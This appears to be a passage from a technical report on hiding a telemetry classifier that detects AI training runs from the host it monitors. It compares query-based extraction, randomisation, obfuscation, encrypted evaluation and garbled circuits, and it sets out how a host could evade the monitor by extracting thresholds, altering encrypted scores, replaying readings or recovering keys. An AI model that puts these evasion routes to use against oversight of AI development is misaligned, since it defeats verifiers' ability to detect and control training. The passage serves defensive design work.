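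Recent work on other models also gives reasons to doubt query limits. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), which compares attacks on graph neural networks, finds that success depends mainly on how efficiently the attacker chooses queries, and less on how many it can make. *Let Them Steal* (2026) tests a defence for language models that detects a suspected thief and steers its queries towards decoy knowledge, which is useless for copying the rest of the model. After 1,000 queries, the thief's copy agreed with the original 57.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% without the defence. That gap of 11.3 percentage points narrowed to 8.1 after 2,000 queries, because the thief had begun to exhaust the decoys. Attackers may also paraphrase the protected answers before training on them, and *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) sets up tests of this.

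A verifier could show false labels as decoys to a host that seemed to be probing the classifier, but this would be awkward. The verifier would need to receive the true labels separately, and a host testing the classifier on its own training runs would notice if the labels stopped making sense.

### Adding randomness

Random errors in the visible answers slow the host down but don't limit what it can learn. Suppose the program displays the wrong label one time in four. The host can repeat each test 21 times and take the majority, which is wrong less than 1% of the time. The 180 queries become 3,780, which take about 32 hours on one chip at thirty seconds each. The host could still average out the errors even if the program always made the same error on the same input, because two runs of one job never produce identical telemetry, and the small differences would bring fresh errors.

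Rounding the probabilities is an even weaker defense. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but the attack still did far better than one that used only labels.

Randomness is more useful inside the classifier. A verifier could keep several classifiers and secretly choose one each day. The host might learn from past reactions that a disguise passes 90% of the time, but it couldn't know whether the disguise would pass tomorrow. If the daily results were independent, a 90-day training run would escape every check with a probability of 0.9⁹⁰, or about 1 in 13,000. But if the classifiers share a blind spot, a disguise that exploits it will pass every day. Classifiers that use the same nine signals probably do share some blind spots, so random selection works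 best when the classifiers rely on different evidence. It protects least against a job that finishes in an afternoon, because that job faces only one day's classifier.

### Accepting only authenticated measurements

These query counts are for a host that can feed the program any input it chooses. If the program accepts only readings signed by a trusted sensor, the host must run a real job on a real chip to produce each input. Tramèr and colleagues call queries indirect when the attacker controls only the raw material from which a service computes the features. Lowd and Meek's search can fail under this restriction because the attacker can no longer adjust one feature at a time. Retraining a copy on the answers worked about as well as it did with direct queries, at least for linear models.

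A host also can't produce every combination of readings. Power and temperature tend to rise together, for example, so it may never obtain ten independent equations. But no disguise could produce the missing combinations either, so the host loses little by not knowing how the classifier responds to them.

Authentication does make testing slower and more visible. A host that could see the labels might otherwise try millions of invented readings in an afternoon. With authenticated readings, 180 tests take an hour and a half of chip time, and testing a disguise over a whole day takes a day. If the program runs only on monitored chips, the verifier also receives a record of every test and can look for a host that keeps running short jobs close to the boundary.

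## Can cryptography make a running classifier unreadable?

Cryptographers have two ways to let someone run a program without being able to read it. Obfuscation rewrites the program so that its code is unintelligible, but anyone who runs it still sees the output. Encrypted evaluation keeps the program's secrets encrypted while it runs, so the output is also encrypted and only someone with the key can read it. As of autumn 2026, general obfuscators with a security proof are far too slow for the 400-tree forest in the running example. Encrypted evaluation of such a forest is slow but possible. It also suits verification better, because the host shouldn't see the labels.

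### The perfect black box and the program that defeats it

In 2001, Boaz Barak and six co-authors defined the strongest protection an obfuscator could offer. Under *virtual black-box obfuscation*, the code reveals nothing that its holder couldn't also find by submitting inputs and looking at outputs. Let *O*(*P*) be the obfuscated version of a program *P*. For every efficient attacker *A* who reads the code, there must be an efficient simulator *S* who can only query *P*, such that the difference

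|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*^*P* = 1]|

is negligible. The output 1 stands for any yes-or-no conclusion about the program, such as "the threshold for average power is above 300 watts". If *S* reaches the conclusion as often as *A*, reading the code gave *A* no advantage.

Barak and his co-authors proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof relies on the fact that someone who has a program's code can give it to another program as input, while someone who can only use the program can't. Suppose α and β are random secret strings of 128 bits each. Program *C* outputs β if its input is α, and outputs 0 otherwise. Program *D* takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

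Someone who holds the obfuscated code of both *C* and *D* can run *D* on *C* and get 1. If *C* is secretly replaced by a program that always outputs 0, *D* outputs 0, so the code holder can tell the two cases apart. A user with only query access can't, because they would have to guess α to find an input on which *C* outputs anything but 0, and each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. Querying *D* doesn't help, because the user has no program that turns α into β to give it. Better obfuscation wouldn't stop the code holder, because the obfuscated *C* must still turn α into β.

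*C* and *D* can be two modes of one program. If the *D* mode outputs both secrets instead of 1, the program reveals everything as soon as someone feeds it its own code. The proof needs a further step for circuits because they have a fixed input length and can't take a description larger than themselves as input. Barak and his co-authors solved this by letting the user run *C* inside *D* gate by gate, with the intermediate values encrypted.

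### What the impossibility proof means for a classifier

The proof rules out an obfuscator that works for all programs, but it doesn't cover a forest that takes 270 numbers as input and never runs them as a program. Nobody seems to have proved that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible for a telemetry classifier. But a verifier would need a proof that it is possible for its own classifier, and that doesn't seem to exist either.

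For the simplest classifiers, an obfuscator can meet the definition without protecting anything. A host that sees probabilities can recover the logistic classifier from ten answers, so an "obfuscator" that prints the classifier's ten numbers reveals nothing the host couldn't learn from queries and therefore meets the definition.

The best positive results are for functions that almost never accept, such as a password check. The computer stores a scrambled value of the password and compares it with the scrambled value of whatever the user types. If the password is hard to guess, a thief who reads the file learns little. In 2017, Wichs and Zirdelis, and independently Goyal, Koppula and Waters, extended this to programs that compute any function of the input and release a message only if the result equals a secret target. The target must be hard to guess even for someone who knows the rest of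 the program. Security also depends on the assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, meaning that it is hard to solve linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. Cryptographers have studied this problem since 2005.

A verification classifier has no such target, since the host can easily produce both permitted and flagged inputs. A verifier could hide a narrower test, such as one that recognises the exact digital fingerprint of a forbidden file, but the host could evade it by changing one bit of the file.

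### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Take two programs, *C*₀ and *C*₁, that have the same size and give the same output on every input. An iO scheme must preserve their behaviour, and no efficient test may tell the obfuscated *C*₀ from the obfuscated *C*₁. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, state the condition as

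|Pr[*T*(iO(*C*₀)) = 1] − Pr[*T*(iO(*C*₁)) = 1]| ≤ 1/λ^*c*

for every efficient test *T* and every constant *c*, once the security parameter λ is large enough. The security parameter is the setting that makes a scheme slower and harder to break.

They explain the idea with polynomials. In a smaller version of their example, (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² and 4*xy* always give the same value. Expanding both into a standard form would hide which one the author had written, but for large polynomials the standard form can be too long to write down. An iO scheme instead produces a random-looking form, and no efficient test can tell which of two equivalent expressions it came from.

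A trivial iO scheme replaces a program with a list of its outputs for every possible input. This meets the definition because two equivalent programs produce exactly the same list. The list is impossibly long unless the input is short, and it reveals every label the program assigns. iO therefore hides how a program computes its labels but need not hide the labels themselves, which are what an evader wants to know.

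In 2007, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that efficient iO hides a program as well as any obfuscation can. Suppose *P* is the verifier's classifier and *Q* is the least revealing program of the same size that gives the same labels. No efficient test can tell iO(*P*) from iO(*Q*), so anything the host can learn from iO(*P*), it could also learn from iO(*Q*). Anyone holding *Q* could produce iO(*Q*), so iO(*P*) reveals no more than *Q* does. The verifier can get this guarantee without knowing *Q*, by padding its classifier with idle operations until it is as large as *Q* might be.

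This guarantee would give a verifier some protection, but how much is hard to judge. iO would hide anything about the classifier that a rewrite could remove without changing its labels, such as redundant trees, or an order of tests that shows which disguises the verifier anticipated. If some version of the classifier concealed its blind spots from a reader, the obfuscated version would conceal them too. But if every program that assigns the same labels makes the blind spots easy to find, iO can't hide them, and nobody knows which is true of a given forest.

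### From multilinear maps to standard assumptions

Garg, Gentry, Halevi, Raykova, Sahai and Waters proposed the first candidate construction in 2013. It used multilinear maps, which let a user multiply hidden numbers many times and check whether the result is zero. *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) recounts that a *Wired* headline announced unhackable software and that Sahai corrected it in the comments.

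According to Jain and colleagues, most of the many constructions proposed over the next few years either had no security proof or relied on an assumption invented for the purpose. They say that researchers often broke a scheme or its assumption, repaired it, and then began the cycle again. Researchers then tried to build schemes from maps that multiply fewer hidden numbers. They got down to three, but the same attacks broke the known candidates for these maps. Maps that multiply only two, called bilinear maps, come from elliptic curves, and cryptographers have used them in ordinary encryption for decades.

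Functional encryption was another part of the solution. In a functional encryption scheme, a key for a function *f* turns an encryption of *x* into *f*(*x*) and reveals nothing else about *x*. In 2015, two groups showed how to build iO from it. The obfuscator encrypts the program together with an empty input. A first key turns this ciphertext into two new ones, one containing the program with an input that starts with 0 and the other with an input that starts with 1. The user keeps the one that matches the first bit of the real input, and a second key adds the next bit in the same way. After the last bit, a final key runs the program and outputs the result. The method is slow because each step runs the encryption algorithm inside a decryption.

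In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai combined these ideas into the first iO scheme whose security follows from well-studied assumptions. They initially needed four assumptions but later dropped one, LWE. The first of the remaining three is that noisy linear equations over large number systems are hard to solve. The second is that a random-looking string can be generated even if each of its bits depends on only a few bits of the seed. The third is a standard assumption about bilinear maps. Because the scheme uses bilinear maps, a large quantum computer would break it. This matters less for a classifier than for most secrets, since a host that can't read the code until years later has missed most of its chances to exploit it.

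The result showed that iO is possible, assuming those problems are as hard as they seem, but left open whether anyone could use it. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, estimated that fairly simple calculations would take several days and thought practical use might be twenty or thirty years away. Methods without security proofs have done no better. Jain and colleagues report that participants in a 2021 contest for practical obfuscation methods broke all 97 submitted programs before the contest ended.

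### iO in 2026

The most visible attempt to make iO practical is by Machina iO, a team in PSE, the Ethereum Foundation's group for blockchain privacy technology. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter that accompanied an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. Four bits have only 16 possible values, so a list of 16 outputs could replace the program, and the experiment is useful only as a step towards larger inputs.

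It may not have been a complete obfuscation either. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami lists the limits of the team's code at the time. The code encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit and omitted the step that turns a weaker form of obfuscation into iO. It also included a component that the team had found it couldn't prove secure, and its security settings may have been too optimistic.

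Diamond iO, the team's scheme, replaces the repeated encryption for each input bit with matrix multiplications. The June 2026 version of *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that this makes the conversion from functional encryption to iO at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, and that the conversion now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time. At that share, even if the conversion took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take over 10²⁴ seconds, about two million times the age of the universe. In June 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called the running times "literally galactic", according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*.

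The roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO* scheduled an obfuscation with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. Another version allowed an estimate of the required hardware and running time instead of a working demonstration. In August 2026, the newest obfuscation posts listed on PSE's website were a series from May on decryption keys restricted to particular circuits, and the team doesn't appear to have announced a 64-bit result since. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, call the missing pieces "technically concrete", but only if the scheme's security assumptions hold.

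That condition is doubtful for lattice schemes in general. Lattice problems such as LWE are attractive because they seem to resist quantum computers. But according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), every current lattice-based iO candidate relies on new, non-standard assumptions, and attacks have broken many of them. For example, *Candidate Obfuscation via Oblivious LWE Sampling* (2022) uses an encrypted random-number generator to produce LWE samples, and Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to the conjecture it relies on. Diamond iO depends on a version of the "evasive LWE" assumption and on a new assumption, "all-product LWE". Suegami acknowledges recent attacks on evasive LWE and gives two changes that would prevent them. Suegami and colleagues explain why an older attack doesn't apply to all-product LWE, but few people have had time to look for new attacks.

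In the preprint *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) report what is, as far as they know, the first practical demonstration of iO. They obfuscated a small standard test circuit called C-17 with little overhead. C-17 has five inputs and six logic gates, so a list of its outputs for all 32 possible inputs could replace it. Their method needs a tamper-proof hardware module that holds a secret key, and it relies on unproven, though widely studied, assumptions about the scrambling steps inside common ciphers. The hardware requirement doesn't suit a verifier that turned to cryptography because it didn't trust hardware in the host's building, although the hardware protects only a short key instead of the whole classifier.

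The running example is much larger than any of these. If each of the 270 readings in a window takes 8 bits, the classifier has 2,160 input bits.

| Program | Input bits | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Machina iO's reported circuit | 4 | 16 |
| C-17 in HardCODE | 5 | 32 |
| Machina iO's target for 2026 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Classifier that reads nine one-byte averages | 72 | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| Classifier that reads the full window | 2,160 | about 10⁶⁵⁰ |

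The number of input bits affects security as well as speed. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, describe an "input-length barrier" in all known general constructions, where the security proof loses strength exponentially as the input gets longer. Shi, Ma and Dai, in *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*, explain informally that iO hides the difference between two programs only if they agree on every input, and a proof that turns an attack on iO into a solution of some hard problem seems to have to check this one input at a time. To make up for the loss, the underlying problem has to be harder. For example, if the best attack takes 2^√λ steps, λ must be at least about the square of the input length, which is 4,096 for 64 bits and 4.7 million for 2,160 bits.

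Both papers avoid the barrier by protecting only pairs of programs that have a short mathematical proof of equivalence. Shi and colleagues reduce the overhead to roughly the combined size of the program and the proof, but they still list concretely efficient iO as an open question. The restriction would also weaken the guarantee a verifier gets from Goldwasser and Rothblum's argument. The obfuscated classifier would reveal no more than the least revealing version that has a short proof of equivalence, but the least revealing version overall may not have such a proof.

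A 64-bit obfuscator would almost be enough for a classifier that reads nine one-byte averages, which total 72 bits. But a host that sees the labels can rebuild the logistic version with about 180 queries. Buterin also points out in Unchained's report that obfuscation alone can't stop anyone from copying a program and running it elsewhere. The program would therefore have to encrypt its labels, which encrypted evaluation does without iO.

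### Running a classifier encrypted under the verifier's key

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Adding two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum, and multiplying them gives an encryption of the product (Kun, 2024). On single bits, addition and multiplication act as the logic gates XOR and AND, and any program can be built from those. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any number of both operations, and Kun notes that people have even implemented a complete processor this way.

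The logistic classifier shows how a host could use it. The verifier encrypts the nine weights and the constant under its own key and sends them to the host. The host knows its own measurements, *x*₁ to *x*₉, and computes

*x*₁·Enc(*w*₁) + *x*₂·Enc(*w*₂) + … + *x*₉·Enc(*w*₉) + Enc(*c*) = Enc(*s*).

The host sends the result to the verifier, who decrypts the score *s* and checks it against the threshold. The host runs the classifier without learning the weights or the score, and the verifier learns one number about the window instead of 270. The computation takes a fraction of a second on any computer because it only multiplies encrypted numbers by known ones.

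Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PrivDNN*, call this arrangement the model encryption approach. They contrast it with data encryption, in which the data owner encrypts the data, the model owner computes on it, and the data owner decrypts the answer. Data encryption suits a hospital that wants a diagnosis without revealing its patients' records. It is wrong for verification because the host would decrypt the label and could then lie about it.

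Neural networks are much slower to evaluate than a weighted sum. Ren and colleagues cite CryptoNets, an early system that needed 250 seconds to run a small network that recognises handwritten digits in encrypted images. Their own system encrypts only the neurons that matter most to the network's accuracy and leaves the rest readable, which cuts time and memory by up to 97%. However, the model owner decrypts the encrypted neurons' outputs and returns them to the user. A host could choose inputs, observe these outputs, and work out the hidden weights much as it would those of the logistic classifier. Ren and colleagues also assume that the user doesn't have the owner's training data, and they don't claim to protect the model from someone who does. The host in the running example can record comparable data on its own chips.

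Running a forest under encryption takes more computation than a weighted sum but less than a neural network. Suppose the 166 features are public, the host computes them in the open, and the verifier hides only which feature each test uses and its threshold. If each of the 400 trees contains 200 tests and each feature takes 8 bits, the forest makes 80,000 comparisons per window. Selecting a hidden feature takes fairly little computation, because the host knows all the feature values and only has to add up ciphertexts. The comparisons take more. TFHE, an open-source library first released in 2016, needs about 13 milliseconds per encrypted logic gate on one processor core, and comparing two 8-bit numbers takes the equivalent of 24 gates. The forest would therefore need about seven hours on one core for a single thirty-second window. Newer software and graphics processors are faster, but checking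 all 28.8 million windows that 10,000 chips produce in a day would still be infeasible.

The verifier could check a random sample of windows. The host would store the day's readings and send the verifier commitments, short cryptographic values that fix each window's readings without revealing them. The verifier would then pick 1,000 windows at random. At seven core-hours each, checking them within a day would take about 290 cores, which is a few servers in a building with thousands of AI chips. If training filled 10% of the windows and the classifier caught only half of those, the verifier would see about 77 flags, compared with about 30 from false alarms alone. If training filled 1%, it would see about 35, too few for a single day's sample to prove anything. Sampling can therefore detect large training runs but is weak against small jobs.

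### Tampering with an answer one can't read

Homomorphic encryption hides the classifier, but it doesn't make the host run it honestly. The host can't read Enc(*s*), but it can turn it into an encryption of *s* − 100, which the verifier would decrypt to a score that looks like inference. It can also run the classifier on an old recording or resend yesterday's answer. Ren and colleagues exclude such behaviour by assuming that both sides follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from it. A verifier can't assume that a host that may be violating an agreement will follow the protocol.

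Verifiable FHE would require the host to prove that it ran the agreed computation on the agreed data. Suegami and Bottazzi list a practical implementation of it among the things their project still lacks. Until one exists, the verifier could repeat some evaluations on its own equipment, but it would need the unencrypted readings from those windows. The host might agree to share them, since they cover only nine coarse signals.

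A dishonest host may even be able to steal the verifier's secret key. Encrypted results pick up random noise with each operation, and too much noise makes them undecipherable. To clean up the noise during a long computation, the host needs a bootstrapping key, which contains an encrypted copy of that secret key. *SoK*, a survey of attacks in which someone can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted, warns that an attacker who gets parts of the bootstrapping key decrypted can recover bits of the secret key. The host could therefore send a piece of the bootstrapping key in place of a result and watch how the verifier reacts. If each reaction reveals one bit of a 1,000-bit key, a host that sees a label every thirty seconds can recover the key in about eight hours and then decrypt the whole classifier. A host that learns one bit from each monthly inspection would need 83 years. Keeping the labels from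 the host is therefore even more important than with an unencrypted classifier, and the verifier should replace its keys periodically.

The verifier can also cheat, by using the result to learn more about the host's readings than it should. The noise in the encrypted result depends on those readings as well as on the classifier, and the verifier can measure it because it holds the key. The host can mask this noise by adding much larger random noise before it sends the result. The encrypted program could also pack raw readings into its answer. To prevent that, the host can insist on a public circuit in which only the thresholds and the choice of features are secret, and whose last step always produces a single bit.

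### Computing the label jointly

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their inputs without showing them to one another. Andrew Yao's garbled circuits, from the 1980s, are the classic method for two parties. In the running example, the two inputs are the verifier's thresholds and the host's telemetry.

The verifier writes the forest as a circuit of logic gates. For every wire, it chooses two random 128-bit codes, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate so that holding one code for each incoming wire unlocks exactly one code for the outgoing wire. The host receives the encrypted gates and the random-looking codes for the verifier's thresholds. The host gets the codes for its own readings through oblivious transfer, a procedure that gives it the code for each bit without showing the verifier which code it took. The host works through the circuit and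 sends the final code to the verifier, who alone knows whether it means "training".

Garbled circuits prevent two kinds of cheating that homomorphic encryption allows. The host can't change the answer, because it would have to guess the 128-bit code for the other answer. It also can't test disguises on a copy, because each garbled circuit works for only one set of readings, and the verifier has to make a new one for every window.

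The cost is mainly in the amount of data sent. In the half-gates method of Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), an AND gate takes 32 bytes, or 16 if the party that makes the circuit knows one of the gate's inputs, and XOR gates take none. For the same 80,000 tests as before, the comparisons alone come to these amounts:

| What the verifier hides | One window | 1,000 windows a day |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds only | 20 megabytes | 20 gigabytes |
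| Thresholds and the feature each test uses | 1.7 gigabytes | 1.7 terabytes |

The larger daily total needs a steady connection of about 160 megabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre. Measured results from a related method also suggest the task is feasible. Wu, Feng, Naehrig and Lauter reported in 2016 that their protocols evaluated trees with several hundred decision nodes in a few seconds, and that one of the protocols withstood participants who broke the rules. At three seconds per tree, running 400 trees one after another would take 20 minutes per window.

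A dishonest verifier could garble a different circuit from the agreed one, such as one that outputs a bit of the host's raw data. To check for this, the host can ask for many garbled copies, pick some at random, and demand the codes needed to open them. If the opened copies all match the agreed circuit, the unopened ones probably do too. Opening a copy doesn't reveal the thresholds, because they are inputs to the circuit and aren't built into its gates.

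The host can still replay old readings by choosing the codes that stand for them. To prevent this, a trusted meter could compute the features and attach an authentication code, a short value that only someone with the meter's key can produce. The garbled circuit could then check the authentication code before running the forest. With the AES cipher, this check would add about 2 megabytes per window, a tenth of the data required by the version that hides only thresholds. The meter would have to keep its key secret from the host, but it wouldn't contain the classifier. A host that broke open the meter could therefore falsify readings, but wouldn't learn how to disguise its training.

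### Letting the verifier decrypt only the label

Functional encryption could let the verifier run the classifier in its own office, instead of on the host's machines, without seeing the raw readings. A trusted meter would encrypt each window of readings and send it to the verifier, who would hold a key that reveals only the classifier's label.

The difficulty is deciding who issues the key. Whoever holds the master key can create a key for any function, including one that outputs all the readings, so the host won't want the verifier to have it. If the host holds the master key, it ordinarily has to know the classifier to issue a key for it. Function-hiding schemes can conceal the function, but then the host can't easily tell whether it is issuing a key for a classifier or for a program that copies the readings. A third party that both sides trust would solve the problem, but that party could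 also run the classifier itself.

Current functional encryption schemes are efficient only for simple functions such as weighted sums, which would cover the logistic classifier. But each key lets the verifier compute an exact score, and nine keys with independent weights would reveal all nine averages. The host would have to limit the number of keys, but every retrained classifier needs a new one. A forest would probably need functional encryption for arbitrary programs, which accounts for nearly all of Diamond iO's estimated running time.

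## How long does commercial software keep its logic secret from its users?

In publicly recorded cases, skilled people who set out to read protected software have usually needed hours or weeks to do it. Obfuscators with a security proof are too slow to use, so companies rely on methods without one. These methods make a program tedious to read, but companies can only find out how tedious by having people try.

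### Rewriting a program so that it is tedious to read

Suppose that part of the classifier in the running example calls a window training if the average power exceeds 300 watts and the load rises and falls regularly enough:

```
def label(power, rhythm):
    if power > 300 and rhythm > 0.8:
        return "training"
    return "other"
```

Renaming replaces the meaningful words with meaningless ones. It costs nothing in speed and slows only a reader who relies on the names:

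```
def f(a, b):
    if a > 300 and b > 0.8:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Control-flow flattening cuts the program into steps and places them side by side in a loop, where a number *s* determines which step comes next. This adds a few instructions to every step. It slows anyone who reads from top to bottom, because the order of the steps now depends on how *s* changes:

```
def f(a, b):
    s = 7
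    while True:
        if s == 5:
            return 0
        elif s == 2:
            s = 9 if b > 0.8 else 5
        elif s == 9:
            return 1
        elif s == 7:
            s = 2 if a > 300 else 5
```

An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the author knows but a reader has to work out:

```
limit = 300 if (n * n + n) % 2 == 0 else 410
```

For any whole number *n*, *n*² + *n* is even because it equals *n*(*n* + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. The limit is therefore always 300, but an analysis tool that doesn't detect this must also consider 410. The program only has to do a little extra arithmetic. Obfuscators also disguise constants and calculations. For example, they can write 300 as `812 ^ 512`, where `^` compares two numbers bit by bit, or replace *x* + *y* with `(x ^ y) + 2 * (x & y)`.

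Virtualisation translates the program into a private instruction set and ships it with an interpreter, a small virtual machine that carries out the instructions:

```
code = [4, 0, 300, 4, 1, 0.8, 6]
```

Here 4 means "return 0 unless the input with this index exceeds this number", and 6 means "return 1". An analyst has to work out how the interpreter works before they can understand the list. Virtualisation is the slowest of these techniques because each original instruction can turn into dozens. Developers therefore often apply it only to the most sensitive parts of a program.

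Packing stores the program in compressed or encrypted form and unpacks it in memory at the start. It delays start-up and blocks static analysis, which means reading a program without running it. But an analyst can run the program and copy the unpacked version from memory. Anti-debugging is aimed at dynamic analysis, in which the analyst runs the program and watches it. For instance, the program can time itself and give a false answer if somebody has paused it:

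```
t = clock()
r = f(a, b)
if clock() - t > 0.01:
    r = 0
```

Checks that detect pauses in a program's execution take almost no time, but the host controls the whole machine, including the clock, and can hide the pauses by running the program in an emulator.

Speed is hardly a constraint for a verification classifier. Each of the 400 trees has 200 tests, but a window passes through only about eight per tree, so the classifier makes roughly 3,000 comparisons every thirty seconds. A processor core executes billions of instructions a second, so the classifier could run a thousand times slower and still keep up. The verifier could therefore use every technique at once.

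The processor still has to compare the average power with 300 in some form, so the obfuscator has to disguise the values as well as the instructions. Otherwise, a host can log every comparison in an emulator and collect the thresholds without understanding the surrounding code.

### What a language model can undo

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) describes tests from April 2026 of how well Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, could read obfuscated programs. The target was a small password-checking program that doesn't contain the password, so the model had to understand the calculation and reverse it. The researchers prepared 22 versions, 21 of them protected with an academic obfuscator called Tigress. The model had professional tools for reading machine code but could not run the program.

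Two tests crashed. In the other 20, the model recovered the password eight times. It succeeded on the unprotected version, four of the six versions protected with one technique, and three of the six protected with two. It failed on all seven versions with heavier combinations. The table shows some of the results.

| Protection | Password recovered | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
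| Disguised arithmetic | Yes | $0.47 | 2 minutes |
| Flattening | Yes | $1.27 | 7 minutes |
| Disguised constants | Yes | $1.65 | 10 minutes |
| Virtual machine | Yes | $6.00 | 25 minutes |
| Machine code generated during the run | No | $5.90 | 32 minutes |
| One virtual machine inside another | No | About $6 | Stopped |

The researchers then raised Tigress to its strongest settings for six protected versions that the model had solved. The model solved all six again, though the hardest now cost $6.60 instead of $1.47 and took 35 minutes instead of eight.

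Elastic Security Labs also used the same model to design obfuscation against itself. One design wraps the program in 100,000 layers of encryption, each containing part of the key to the next. The program runs in about 55 milliseconds, but the model had to imitate the decryption step by step and reached the $10 spending limit after 56 minutes. Another design scatters the password check over 20 of 3,000 similar functions. The model solved the first version in under 12 minutes by finding an instruction pattern that all the functions shared, but failed on a second version that varied the pattern and mixed 91 irrelevant functions into the sequence. A third design hides the check inside a modified encryption library. It defeated the model at the seventh attempt, though the researchers expect a skilled human to solve it in under five minutes.

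These designs would give a verifier less protection than the results suggest, because a host can run the program. When it does, the 100,000 layers remove themselves in 55 milliseconds and leave the original program in memory. Elastic Security Labs expects the advantage to shrink as models get tools for running code. A $10 limit also makes sense for a company that scans thousands of suspicious files, but not for a host with one classifier to read and a training run worth millions. That host may well be an AI developer with better models than the verifier. Stronger models have also appeared since April 2026, so the failures in the table are more likely to be out of date than the successes.

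The same tools also help the verifier somewhat. The researchers concluded that a motivated person could build effective obfuscation of this kind in a long weekend, so a verifier could obfuscate each release differently.

### Hiding a key in a program that the attacker holds

White-box cryptography is meant to hide a secret key inside software even when the attacker can read and alter everything. Streaming services and payment apps use it on devices that lack secure storage. A verification classifier might need it to sign its labels, so the verifier can tell that the host didn't invent them. A host that extracted the signing key could attach a valid "not training" label to any window.

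Stanley Chow and colleagues proposed the first designs in the early 2000s. Suppose one step of a cipher combines an input byte with a secret key byte. The designer replaces the step with a table that lists the result for each of the 256 possible inputs. The designer then scrambles the results with a random code that the next table undoes, so no single table reveals the key byte. The tables become very large for complicated operations.

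In 2016, Joppe Bos and colleagues showed how to break many such programs without understanding them. The attacker runs the program on many inputs and records the values it reads and writes in memory. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, the attacker predicts one bit that the cipher should compute for each input. Predictions based on the correct value tend to match recorded bits. The attacker repeats this for each key byte. The method resembles attacks that measure a chip's power consumption, but the memory recordings contain no noise.

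According to the organisers of the WhibOx contest (2019), some companies developed their own ways of hiding keys in software, and kept them secret, because there were no sound academic designs. The contest lets designers submit programs containing hidden keys without explaining how they work, and anyone may try to extract the keys. In the first two editions the hidden key was for AES, a standard cipher, and in the next two it was for ECDSA, a standard method of signing messages.

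| Year | Hidden key | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | At least 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Almost 5 days |

Attackers eventually broke every entry. Three programs were still unbroken when the 2019 contest ended, but Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020) broke them afterwards in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*. Masked programs like these split each sensitive value into several random-looking shares. The attack found which shares belonged together by checking which values the program multiplied with one another.

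Goubin and colleagues report that 86% of the 94 entries in the CHES 2017 challenge were broken in less than a day. That figure overstates how often white-box protection failed so quickly, because 37 of the entries were ordinary AES programs with no such protection, as Alpírez Bock and Treff found in *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*. Without those, about three-quarters of the entries were broken within a day.

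*ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) reports that automated attacks broke most of the 2021 entries. One attack replaced the arithmetic library that many entries used with a modified copy that logged every number passed to it. The log revealed the secrets of 32% of the entries. Another attack targeted the secret number that each ECDSA signature needs, which must be different every time. The attacker can disable any outside source of randomness, so the program has to derive this number from the message. In 60% of the entries, two different messages produced the same number, which is enough to calculate the key. The library attack could also work against a classifier that passes its features or thresholds to a standard numerical library.

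The contests don't show how long the best commercial products last, because companies rarely submit them openly or publish their failures. Designers also had to keep their programs within size and time limits, which were 20 megabytes and three seconds in 2021, and a classifier could exceed both. On the other hand, the attackers had little to gain. The WhibOx contest (2024) offered $2,000 in total, shared between designers and attackers, and its most successful attacking team broke 46 programs.

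The difference between AES and ECDSA may matter more for a classifier. Designers had worked on white-box AES for over fifteen years before the 2019 contest, whereas Barbu and colleagues say that research on white-box ECDSA hardly existed in 2021. There seems to be even less research on forests that hide their thresholds from someone who watches them run. The first attempts to build one might therefore last hours, like the ECDSA programs, rather than weeks.

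### Classifiers that companies shipped to their opponents

In early August 2021, Apple announced a system to find child sexual abuse material on customers' devices before their photos reached iCloud. The system used NeuralHash, a neural network that condenses a picture into a short code, or hash, and is meant to give a picture and its altered copies the same hash. The phone would compare these hashes with those in a database of known illegal pictures.

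On 18 August 2021, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash, whose code the developer had found hidden in iOS 14.3 (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). Within hours, someone else claimed to have produced two different pictures with the same hash, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Apple had released iOS 14.3 in December 2020, so the code had been on phones for eight months, but people had known it was worth looking for only for about two weeks.

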